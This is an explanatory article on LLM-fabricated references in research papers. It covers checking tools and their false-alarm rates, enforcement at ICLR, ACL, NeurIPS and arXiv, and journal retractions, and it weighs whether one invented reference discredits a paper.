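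## What journals, preprint servers and conferences check and punish

Software can do most of the checking for invented references. Authors could run it on their manuscripts before submitting, but many don't check at all. In a survey of 97 researchers by Xu and colleagues, 41.5% copied reference records into their papers without checking them, according to Tay, of Singapore Management University's library.

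### How a reference checker works

A reference-checking program first splits each bibliography entry into authors, title, year, journal and any identifier. If the entry has a DOI, the program can retrieve the matching record from Crossref, which registers DOIs for most scholarly publishers. PubMed identifiers work the same way for biomedical papers. If there is no identifier, the program searches for the title in a large database such as OpenAlex. It then compares the record with the printed reference and sends doubtful cases to a person.

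The comparison needs a threshold. Suppose the program divides the number of words that two titles share by the number of distinct words in the two titles combined, and accepts a score of 80% or more. A 12-word title with one word missing scores 11/12, or 92%, and passes. Tay found a record in which "Cite Unseen" had become "Unseen". If "Cite Unseen" were the whole title, the record would score 50% and fail, even though the work is real. A lower threshold would accept it, but would also accept invented titles that share most of their words with real ones.

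The many free checkers all work in roughly this way. Tay ran one of them on 100 references from Consensus and Undermind, two AI search services for academic papers. It matched 93, including 14 with small errors such as a different year. It flagged the other seven as suspicious, but all were real. Some appeared in the databases under an earlier title, and others had no DOI or a wrong first author. Since the sample contained no invented references, the test doesn't show how many the checker would catch. In Badalova and Mayr's test, RefChecker caught nearly all the faulty references but also flagged about half of the sound ones.

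Less is known about the tools publishers use to find invented references. Chris Graf, Springer Nature's research integrity director, told Retraction Watch that hallucinated references were an area the company was "actively exploring". Springer Nature already has its own AI tool for finding irrelevant references, but it could flag real references and miss invented ones, which usually look relevant. No large publisher seems to have released accuracy figures for a tool that finds invented references.

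### Most flags can be wrong

Suppose a checker examines 1,000,000 references, of which 0.27% are invented, the rate that Zhao and colleagues estimated for PubMed Central. It catches all 2,700 invented references but also flags 1% of the 997,300 genuine ones. That makes 12,673 flags, and only about one in five is right. In general,

share of flags that are right = p·s / (p·s + (1 − p)·a)

where p is the share of references that are invented, s is the share of those that the checker catches and a is the share of genuine references that it wrongly flags. The table keeps p at 0.27% and s at 100%.

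| Genuine references wrongly flagged | Total flags | Flags that are right | Honest papers with at least one flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 2,800 | 96% | 0.5% |
| 0.1% | 3,697 | 73% | 5% |
| 1% | 12,673 | 21% | 39% |
| 7% (as in Tay's test) | 72,511 | 4% | 97% |

The last column assumes 50 references per paper and independent errors. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, a journal that automatically rejected every flagged paper would reject about two in five honest papers. To reject fewer than one honest paper in 1,000, its checker could flag no more than one genuine reference in 50,000.

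A false-alarm rate of 1% is realistic. Zhao and colleagues' software failed to match 1.54% of references after two rounds of searching, and most of those were probably real. In practice, false alarms also cluster in the same papers, because databases cover old books and non-English works poorly. An automatic rule would therefore affect fewer honest papers than the table suggests, but it would repeatedly affect historians and people who cite non-English research.

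The remedy is to have a person check each flag, but at the pace of Xu and colleagues' 16 checkers, 12,673 flags would take about five months. Checking would still greatly improve accuracy. If the checkers wrongly confirmed one false flag in 50, about 200 false flags would remain, and 93% of the confirmed cases would be right.

### Rejections at ICLR and ACL

ICLR had a workload close to this example. It received 19,525 submissions for 2026, or nearly 800,000 references at about 40 per submission. ICLR (2026) reported that its software, which searched several databases and the web, had "a significant false positive rate". For instance, it flagged real papers whose titles the authors had translated into English.

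Area chairs, who each oversee reviews for a group of papers, checked the flags first. The program chairs, who run the selection, then checked them again, so at least three people looked at every flagged paper. They rejected each paper with a confirmed hallucinated reference, and authors could appeal. ICLR rejected 779 submissions for breaking any of its rules. It doesn't say how many had invented references, but they can't be more than 4% of all submissions.

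The ICLR check also looked for "egregiously incorrect bibliographic information", so a badly corrupted reference to a real paper could count as well.

ACL ran software checks later in the process, on the final versions of accepted papers, when it no longer had to keep the authors anonymous. It had already rejected some submissions in which reviewers found nonexistent references. Human experts confirmed that more than 100 of the accepted papers also cited work that didn't exist, and ACL rejected those too, although some authors might already have booked their travel. The authors must resubmit in the normal way. ACL rejected the papers whether a person or an LLM had written the reference, so it didn't need to prove AI use.

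Other conferences have rules but have not reported comparable enforcement. Under the NeurIPS handbook (2026), authors are responsible for every reference, and hallucinated citations violate the conference's Code of Conduct. Agarwal and colleagues explain that ICML rejected 497 papers in 2026 over reviewers' use of LLMs, not over invented references.

### Detectors of AI-written text

Some organisers also screen papers for AI-written text. ICLR used detectors only to decide which papers to examine more closely, and promised to act only if a senior reviewer found concrete evidence, such as a hallucinated reference.

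NeurIPS went further in its 2026 track for position papers, which argue for a point of view. Authors could use AI only for copy-editing and similar small changes to the text. The track's chairs enforced this rule with Pangram, an AI-text detector (NeurIPS, 2026). Pangram divides a paper into passages and flags those it estimates have a probability above 0.75 of containing AI-generated text. The paper's score is the share of passages flagged.

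When Pangram checked passages of its usual 250 to 350 words, 42.7% of submissions scored at least 90%, compared with only 12.7% for passages of about 100 words. The chairs chose the shorter passages so that a few AI-written sentences wouldn't count as a whole AI-written page. But Pangram also missed more AI-written text with the shorter passages, and only seven of ten papers that ChatGPT had generated for the test scored 90% or higher.

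The chairs rejected 178 of the 969 submissions, normally without appeal. For another 123, they let authors try to prove, with saved earlier versions, that the ideas were their own. Of the 178 rejected, 77 had scores of at least 90%. The chairs rejected the other 101 under lower thresholds because of additional evidence, such as undeclared AI use or another rejected submission by the same author.

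It isn't clear how many of these authors had followed the rule. Audits of Pangram reported a false-positive rate below 0.1%, which would mean about one wrongly flagged paper at most. The chairs also ran it on 159 papers published at another conference before ChatGPT, and none scored 50% or higher, so the false-positive rate for text written without AI is very probably below 2%.

The harder case is an author who used AI only for permitted copy-editing. The chairs tested permitted uses on only ten passages. Pangram flagged none of them, but with so small a sample the true error rate could be as high as 26%. The study of polished peer reviews described earlier found a rate of about 3%. A paper gets a high score only if the detector flags most of its passages, so scattered errors would not produce one, but an author's edited style might trigger the detector throughout the paper.

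The base-rate problem is milder here because AI writing is far more common than invented references. Suppose 300 of 1,000 papers break the rule, and a detector catches 70% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would flag 210 papers correctly and seven wrongly, so 97% of its flags would be right, but the wrongly flagged authors would still need a way to appeal.

Even a perfect detector of AI text would not show whether a paper contains fabrications, because researchers can use an LLM to polish accurate work and can invent references without one.

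### Disclosure and responsibility

Most journals start from the same two rules. A chatbot can't be an author, because it can't take responsibility for the work, and authors should disclose how they used AI. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many medical journals follow, recommends both rules, as does the Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises editors. The largest publishers have similar rules.

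Conferences differ on how much LLM use authors must disclose. ICLR required authors to disclose any use. NeurIPS's main track exempts grammar suggestions, editing help and basic coding assistance, but asks authors to describe an LLM that is an important part of their method.

Disclosure does little to stop invented references, because authors would presumably delete any they knew a chatbot had invented and can't disclose the ones they haven't noticed. This may be why none of the authors in Bienz and colleagues' study disclosed using AI for citations. Holding authors responsible for everything in a paper is more useful, because an editor can do it without finding out how an invented reference got there.

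### arXiv's one-year ban

In May 2026, arXiv set a standard penalty for breaking that rule. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computer science section, announced on X that authors who submit unchecked LLM output face a one-year ban. The ban requires "incontrovertible evidence" that the authors did not check what the LLM had generated, according to the post as quoted by FlowingData (2026). This evidence can include a hallucinated reference, a leftover chatbot comment or an instruction to fill in the real numbers from an experiment. Dietterich told Nature that arXiv had already penalised some authors, but had no standard sanctions for AI misuse. Moderators will consider appeals.

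Accounts differ on what happens after the year. Dietterich said that a reputable peer-reviewed venue would have to accept each later paper before the author could post it. Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, told CERN Courier (2026) that authors can ask for reinstatement and that only some will have to submit peer-reviewed work first, typically three papers.

All co-authors usually share responsibility, provided they agreed to be listed. If one member of a collaboration of thousands of physicists posted a bad manuscript, arXiv would let the collaboration identify and discipline that person, and might also suspend them, but it would not suspend everyone else. Sigurðsson said outsiders had sometimes listed a collaboration as an author without telling it.

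ArXiv finds suspect papers through a detection algorithm and reader complaints. In May it banned an unspecified number of authors over hallucinated references, according to 澎湃新闻 (2026), a Chinese news outlet summarising a Nature report. Research integrity experts welcomed the policy but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026).

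The estimated number of invented references supports their doubts. Zhao and colleagues put it at 3,353 for arXiv in August 2025. At two per affected paper, that would mean almost 1,700 papers in a month. Dietterich said in October that arXiv was testing LLM-based checks but was far from using them. According to Sigurðsson, new tools are easy to find but slow to test and install, and they soon go out of date as AI improves and authors adapt.

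The demand for incontrovertible evidence protects honest authors from the errors in the table above, but it also means the ban will mostly catch careless authors, who are easy to punish when they leave a chatbot's comment in the text. Someone who deletes the comment but keeps one plausible invented reference will probably avoid the ban.

### Two papers a month

ArXiv's second measure has, since 1 October 2026, limited each submitter to two new papers per calendar month and three active submissions. Avasthi (2026), a critic of the cap, points out that rejected papers count toward it.

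Boboris (2026) explains in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* that there used to be a practical limit on how fast anyone could write papers, and arXiv's moderators dealt with the few people who far exceeded it. AI has removed that limit. Monthly submissions took eight years to double, from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, then almost doubled again in two years, to 40,363 in September 2026. arXiv also received nearly 9,000 support tickets that month. Boboris calls the cap a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation.

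The cap applies equally to careful and careless authors, so its effect on fabrication depends on whether the most prolific submitters also write the worst papers. Brian Nosek, who directs the Center for Open Science, told Nature of "informal evidence" that a small number of people produce much of the low-quality AI material. If so, a cap could remove a lot of it with little effect on everyone else.

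ArXiv received about 42,000 papers in October, the first month of its author cap, which was more than in September, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). Perhaps most of the growth comes from people who write only one or two papers a month. Teams can also get around the cap by having co-authors take turns submitting, as the physicist Victor Galitski warned. One month is too short to judge the cap's effect, and submissions might have risen further without it.

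Sigurðsson admitted that the limit delays many good papers, and nearly 4,000 manuscripts were waiting for release in October. Almost 300 volunteers moderate submissions. SocArXiv, a smaller server for the social sciences, allows each author one paper a week. Its director, Philip Cohen, told Nature that there can be good reasons to upload three papers at once, but that a rapid series is more often a sign of AI-generated junk.

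Natalie Khalil, who founded an AI reviewing company, argues that rejected papers will go to other servers. She would rather arXiv checked more, for example by verifying references and testing whether a paper's code reproduces its results. On the one-year ban, Dietterich answered that arXiv should not accept bad work just because it could be published elsewhere.

### After publication

Journals usually do nothing about invented references in papers they have already published. Particle.news reports that when Topaz and colleagues carried out the Lancet audit, journals had not retracted 98.4% of the affected papers. That means they had retracted about 45 of 2,810. Some of this inaction is understandable, because many of the papers were only months old, investigations take time, and the audit probably flagged some real references. Journals may also not have known about many of the invented references,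 which presumably came to light only through the audit.

On 13 November 2025, *DARU Journal of Pharmaceutical Sciences* published an article criticising PubPeer. Five of the article's 17 references appeared not to exist, according to Retraction Watch's *Springer Nature flags paper with fabricated reference* (2025). One listed Ivan Oransky, Retraction Watch's co-founder, as the author of a 2019 *Nature* article that he never wrote.

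Two of the other invented references had working DOIs. One led to an interview with a different scientist, and the other to a study of rabbits' hips. A checker that tested only whether the DOIs worked would have passed both.

The journal's editor-in-chief, Mohammad Abdollahi, said that it had checked the article with one program for plagiarism and another for AI-generated text, and that both results were negative. Two of the authors had asked ChatGPT to check the references. The article disclosed that the authors had used AI for some language editing and said that they had reviewed the content.

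Abdollahi was also the article's last author, which made it hard for the journal to investigate itself. He told Retraction Watch that he had been "really blind to the submission process". Springer Nature called the case complex because it publishes the journal for the Tehran University of Medical Sciences, which owns it. Six days after publication, the journal added a note saying that the editor knew of concerns. On 4 November 2026, almost a year later, it had not updated the article, according to Retraction Watch's *A year later, Springer Nature journal hasn’t updated article with fake reference* (2026).

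*Disability Studies Quarterly* handled a similar discovery much faster. Two weeks after an issue came out in 2026, a reader told the editors that one of its articles cited a work the reader had never written. The editors audited all 117 of the article's footnotes and found five more citations that appeared to be hallucinated. The author confirmed having used AI to generate a list of references to strengthen the paper, and the journal retracted the article (Brune, Grushkin and Nebraska Lynch, 2026, *Editors' Introduction*).

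All six false citations had entered the manuscript after the first peer review. A check at submission would have missed them, which is a good reason to check the final version, as ACL did. The journal already prohibited nearly all AI-generated content. It now also requires a DOI link for every citation that has one, so that copy-editors can test the link. Many books and older articles have no DOI, so an invented reference to a book or older article could still get through.

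The editors also wrote to the scholars the article had falsely cited. One of them, Harvard historian of science Sarah Richardson, praised the email in Retraction Watch's *Above and beyond* (2026) and said she suspected that most hallucinated citations "are never discovered".

### Correction or retraction

A correction works well for a corrupted reference because the journal can print the right details, but an invented reference has none. The authors have to either delete it and leave the claim unsupported, or find a real source for a sentence they have already written. Either may be enough for a minor claim, but if the paper's argument depends on the claim, someone has to reassess the paper.

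A retraction also removes support from later work that cited the paper. Retraction makes sense when there are so many false references that an editor can no longer trust the rest. According to Tay, Springer Nature gave this reason for retracting a book on machine learning after it failed to verify 25 of the book's 46 references.

| Publication | References that did not exist or could not be verified | Outcome |
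|---|---|---|
| Springer Nature article described by Tay | 12 of 14 | Retraction |
| Springer Nature book on machine learning | 25 of 46 | Retraction |
| Hong Kong fertility paper | at least 20 of 61 | Retraction |
| *DARU* article on PubPeer | 5 of 17 | Editor's note, no update a year later |
| *Disability Studies Quarterly* article | 6 of 117 footnotes | Retraction |

*Disability Studies Quarterly* retracted its article, which had by far the smallest share of false references. The *DARU* article carried only a note, although almost a third of its references were in doubt. Five publicised cases can't establish a pattern, but they suggest that the outcome depends heavily on the editor.

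Neither remedy removes the invented reference from databases that have already copied it.

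## Whether one invented reference discredits a paper

Editors who retract a paper over a few invented references are usually treating them as evidence about the rest of the paper. The argument has three premises:

1. An invented reference shows that the authors did not check that part of the paper.
2. Authors who did not check one part probably did not check others.
3. Readers cannot check the rest themselves.

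So readers should not trust the paper.

ArXiv gives this argument as the reason for its one-year ban. In the announcement quoted by FlowingData, Dietterich wrote that if there is clear proof that authors did not check an LLM's output, "we can't trust anything in the paper". Dietterich put the second premise to Nature as a question: "what else are they not checking for?" David Sanders, a biologist at Purdue University, makes the same point about data in Grove (2026), *Do we need harsher sanctions for research misconduct?* The third premise usually goes unstated, but the argument depends on it because a reader who could easily check the results would not have to rely on trust.

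### Correct lists that a tool changed

The first premise is doubtful because an author can check a reference list carefully and still publish a fake reference. Jessica (2026), in *Machine learning research is not serious research*, a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, describes a friend who was rushing to meet a deadline and gave an LLM a complete and correct list of citations, asking it only to fix the formatting. The LLM added a nonexistent paper, supposedly by the friend and several renowned researchers, and the friend submitted the list without noticing.

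Authors can also copy a fake reference from a source they trust. Sakai and colleagues found a Google Scholar entry for a nonexistent 2024 conference paper, which at least two real papers had cited. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) traces one invented reference in a NeurIPS paper to an early version of another preprint, whose authors later corrected it. Ansari suspects an LLM learned the reference from its training data, but an author could also have copied it directly.

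In all these cases, nobody looked up every entry in the final list, so a narrower version of the first premise holds. But the fake reference doesn't show that the authors had not read the literature, or that an LLM wrote their text. If nothing in the text cites the fake entry, a formatting tool may well have added it. If a specific sentence depends on the entry, a formatting accident is less likely but still possible, because a tool can also rewrite a real reference beyond recognition. One commenter on Jessica's post thought such accidents were extremely rare and that most authors just ask an LLM for text with references. There seem to be no figures on this.

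### From careless references to careless results

Most affected papers contain only one or two invented references, which seems to count against the second premise. Such papers made up 91% of the affected papers in the Lancet audit and 49 of the 53 in GPTZero's list for NeurIPS 2025, though GPTZero's page also gives the total as 51. Ansari infers that most of these authors used AI cautiously, to polish citations or fill gaps.

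The low counts are weak evidence of that. Suppose an LLM supplies all 40 references in a paper and nobody checks them. If it invents 3% of references and the errors are independent, 83% of the papers with any invented references will have only one or two. At GPT-4's 2023 rate of 18%, fewer than 2% would have so few. A low count therefore suggests that the authors did not take the whole list from an old model, but they could have taken it from a better one without checking it.

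Invented references also cluster. The 100 on GPTZero's list were in 53 of the 4,841 papers it checked, and at least half of those 53 had two or more. If the references had been distributed at random, they would have been in about 99 papers. An editor who finds one invented reference has a good reason to check the paper's other references.

The strict argument also depends on a link between invented references and unreliable results, and the evidence for that is much weaker. Zhao and colleagues take the higher rate of invented references in manuscripts that arXiv rejected as a sign that such references accompany other faults. But those faults may not be errors in the data. arXiv's moderators also use automated tools to screen submissions, and if those tools react to AI-sounding text, heavy LLM use alone could produce the association.

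Edward Tian, chief executive of GPTZero, which sells AI detectors, said that about half of the affected NeurIPS papers were probably AI-generated or involved a lot of AI use (Goldman, 2026, *NeurIPS, one of the world’s top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers*). Even by his estimate, the other half showed no sign of heavy AI use.

No study seems to have tested whether papers with invented references have more errors in their data or results. Researchers could test this by matching each affected paper that has public code and data with an unaffected paper from the same conference, then having people rerun the analyses without knowing which papers had invented references.

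A modest link between invented references and serious errors would not be enough to discredit a paper over one invented reference. Suppose 10% of papers in a field have a serious error in their results. If invented references were three times as common in those papers as in the rest, finding one would raise the chance of a serious error to 25%. They would have to be more than nine times as common to make a serious error more likely than not.

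The link may also depend on why the authors did not check the references. Another commenter on Jessica's post pointed out that many researchers see citations as a formality, as when a medical paper cites statistics to show that a disease is bad. Such an author might ignore them but check every measurement twice. An author who had an LLM write the whole paper is a much greater worry.

### What readers can check

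The third premise holds for most laboratory work, because readers have to take the authors' word for the measurements. It doesn't hold for a mathematical proof, which a mathematician can check line by line whatever is in the bibliography. Nor does it hold for a computer experiment if the code and data are public, because readers can rerun it.

An invented reference matters most in a review article, where the references are the evidence and people read the review to avoid looking them all up. David Resnik, a research integrity specialist at the US National Institutes of Health, told Retraction Watch that whether to retract depends on the citation's role in supporting the results. Topaz, who led the Lancet audit, agrees and thinks a correction may be more proportionate than a retraction for one or two references that are incidental to the findings.

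A reader with 50 other papers to get through can reasonably set aside a paper with one invented reference until its authors have shown that the rest is sound. In that sense the paper should not be trusted, though the evidence does not show that it is probably wrong. The British Educational Research Association's journals take a similar approach. According to Grove, they use software to screen submissions for faulty references, and an editor looks more closely at suspect papers, particularly those with many errors.

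ArXiv can act on an even weaker conclusion, because it only decides whether to host a manuscript. Dietterich also told Nature that arXiv was publicising its penalties to deter careless use of AI. Those grounds could justify the ban even if most of the affected papers had correct results.

### The NeurIPS statement and its critics

The best-known lenient statement came from the NeurIPS board in January 2026, in response to GPTZero's findings. The board told Fortune that even if 1.1% of papers had incorrect references because of LLMs, their content was "not necessarily invalidated". It suggested, for example, that authors may have given an LLM a partial description of a real work and asked for a formatted reference. According to Goldman, the board also said that working out the implications would take much more effort.

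Jim Miller, an economist at Smith College, compares an invented reference to driving 3 mph over the speed limit, which deserves a ticket but not "the death penalty". A colleague quoted in spinellis.gr's *A controversial proposal for hallucinated references* called invented references "very much typos". Sakai and colleagues argue that conferences accepted papers with invented references for their substance and should encourage corrections instead of punishing authors afterwards.

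Ansari rejects the comparison with typos because a reader can still find a source if "Smith" is misspelled "Smtih", but can't find a paper that doesn't exist. Jessica thinks the organisers should treat hallucinated references, however few, as seriously as hallucinated experimental results. On this view, authors who don't check an LLM's citations either don't understand its errors or don't make accuracy a priority, and machine learning researchers can hardly claim not to understand the errors. Jessica is more concerned about the board's apparent tolerance of made-up evidence than about whether the 2025 papers are corrected or retracted.

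The board was right that a sound proof stays sound when its bibliography contains a fake reference. Jessica's comparison goes too far for incidental references, because authors can often delete one without changing their findings, which they can't do with an invented measurement. But the board's statement gives no reason to think that the rest of an affected paper is sound, and it doesn't say what the authors should have to do.

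Miller also argues that hallucinated references are too obviously wrong to damage the literature. That is hard to accept, because at least three reviewers missed them in each NeurIPS paper and Google Scholar listed one as real. Miller argues more persuasively that it is much worse to cite a real paper for something it doesn't say.

### Three authors, three degrees of fault

Suppose three researchers each publish a review article with one invented reference.

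Anna finds and reads every source herself, then asks a chatbot to put the list in the journal's format. The chatbot adds an invented paper, and she doesn't notice. She didn't know a formatting request could do this.

Ben asks a chatbot for ten references to support paragraphs he has already written. A co-author found two fake references in Ben's last manuscript, so he knows the risk, but he pastes in all ten without looking them up.

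Clara looks up a reference that a chatbot gave her and finds that it doesn't exist. She leaves it in her paper because a reviewer asked for a source.

Under the US misconduct rule, Anna was careless but probably made an honest error, because she was not indifferent to a risk she knew about. Ben fits the definition of recklessness, and his conduct probably departs far enough from accepted practice to count as misconduct. Many researchers copy reference records without checking them, but copying the record of a paper one has found is very different from citing ten papers one has never looked for. Clara acted knowingly, and hers is the clearest case of misconduct.

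Even Clara's reference might fall outside the federal definition of fabrication if it appeared in the introduction to a laboratory study, but her university or the journal could still act. The Committee on Publication Ethics treats falsified references as serious misconduct, according to *Against Moral Panic and Citation Fiction*, a commentary that criticises another article's apparently invented sources.

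The three references could look identical in print. An investigator would need drafts, chat logs or earlier warnings to tell the cases apart, and would have to weigh the author's account. Retraction Watch's *Librarian finds preposterous number of fake references* (2026) describes an author who said the references had been submitted by mistake and that a brain injury had contributed to the oversight. The author then supplied two replacement lists, the first of which contained more nonexistent sources. The librarian who reported the paper could understand how one or two fakes might slip through, but not so many. A large number makes an isolated accident less likely, but an investigator can't tell from the number alone what the author knew.

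A publisher can retract a paper without deciding whether one invented reference would discredit it. In May 2026 the *Journal of Further and Higher Education* published an editorial by its own editors on attacks on academic freedom. Taylor & Francis retracted it after the editors could not explain how several fake references had got in, according to Retraction Watch's *Publisher retracts editorial by education journal’s editors for fake references* (2026).

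### Co-authors, supervisors and toolmakers

Under arXiv's code of conduct, every author takes full responsibility for the whole paper. That is a reasonable rule for deciding who must answer for errors and fix them, but a poor guide to who is to blame. A misconduct finding depends on what each person knew or intended, so Ben's recklessness would not make a statistician who never saw the reference list guilty. The statistician's reputation may still suffer, as Bienz and colleagues point out.

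Miller objects that economics papers pass back and forth between many co-authors, and that it is unreasonable to expect each of them to check every citation. If a paper has 50 references and each takes two minutes to look up, five authors who each checked them all would spend more than eight hours in total. One person could do it in 100 minutes. The co-authors could agree on who will check the list after the last edit, and the others could ask before submission whether that person has done it. A co-author who knows that the list came from a chatbot and doesn't ask is harder to excuse.

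Punishing all co-authors could also harm people who never agreed to be authors. The Decoder reported that some researchers worried others might abuse arXiv's policy by adding false co-authors. ArXiv exempts anyone listed without consent, and its scientific director told CERN Courier that listing someone without consent is itself major misconduct.

Students have less experience and less power than their supervisors. Sholto David, who investigates faulty papers, worries that harsh penalties could be unfair, especially to students, according to Grove. If a supervisor knows that chatbots invent references, tells a new student to use one and never mentions checking, the supervisor may be closer to recklessness than the student. In the Hong Kong fertility case, the professor gave up a post over references that the student had not checked.

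Zhao and colleagues note that the companies that make LLMs tell users to verify the output. That warning makes it harder for users to say they didn't know the risk, but the companies still bear some responsibility because they can prevent many of these errors. Tay describes how a literature search tool can do this. The program labels each paper it retrieves, and the model has to cite those labels. Ordinary code then checks every label in the answer against the retrieved papers and makes the model try again if one doesn't match. Anna had asked for no new references, so a similar check would have caught the one her chatbot added. Clara's chatbot made the same kind of error, but she knew about it before she published, so its maker bears less of the responsibility than the maker of Anna's.

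### Who is harmed

Readers lose time looking for papers that don't exist. Later authors can lose more if a journal retracts a paper they have built on. Tay considers this especially risky for reviews, because other researchers may repeat a review's conclusions many times before anyone checks the evidence.

People credited with work they never wrote have usually done nothing wrong and may never find out. *Nature* reported that the false citation Cabanac found resembled the title of a preprint he had posted in 2021 and never formally published, but listed *Nature* as the journal. Someone who looked it up might wonder whether he had claimed a publication he didn't have. Similarly, a reader could have thought Jessica's friend had made up a collaboration with famous researchers.

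An invented reference can also attribute a claim to a scholar who would reject it, and that scholar may never hear of a correction in the citing paper. Retraction Watch reports that Sarah Richardson, one of the six scholars *Disability Studies Quarterly* notified, had already seen hallucinated citations in her students' work but was surprised to hear of one involving her own work.
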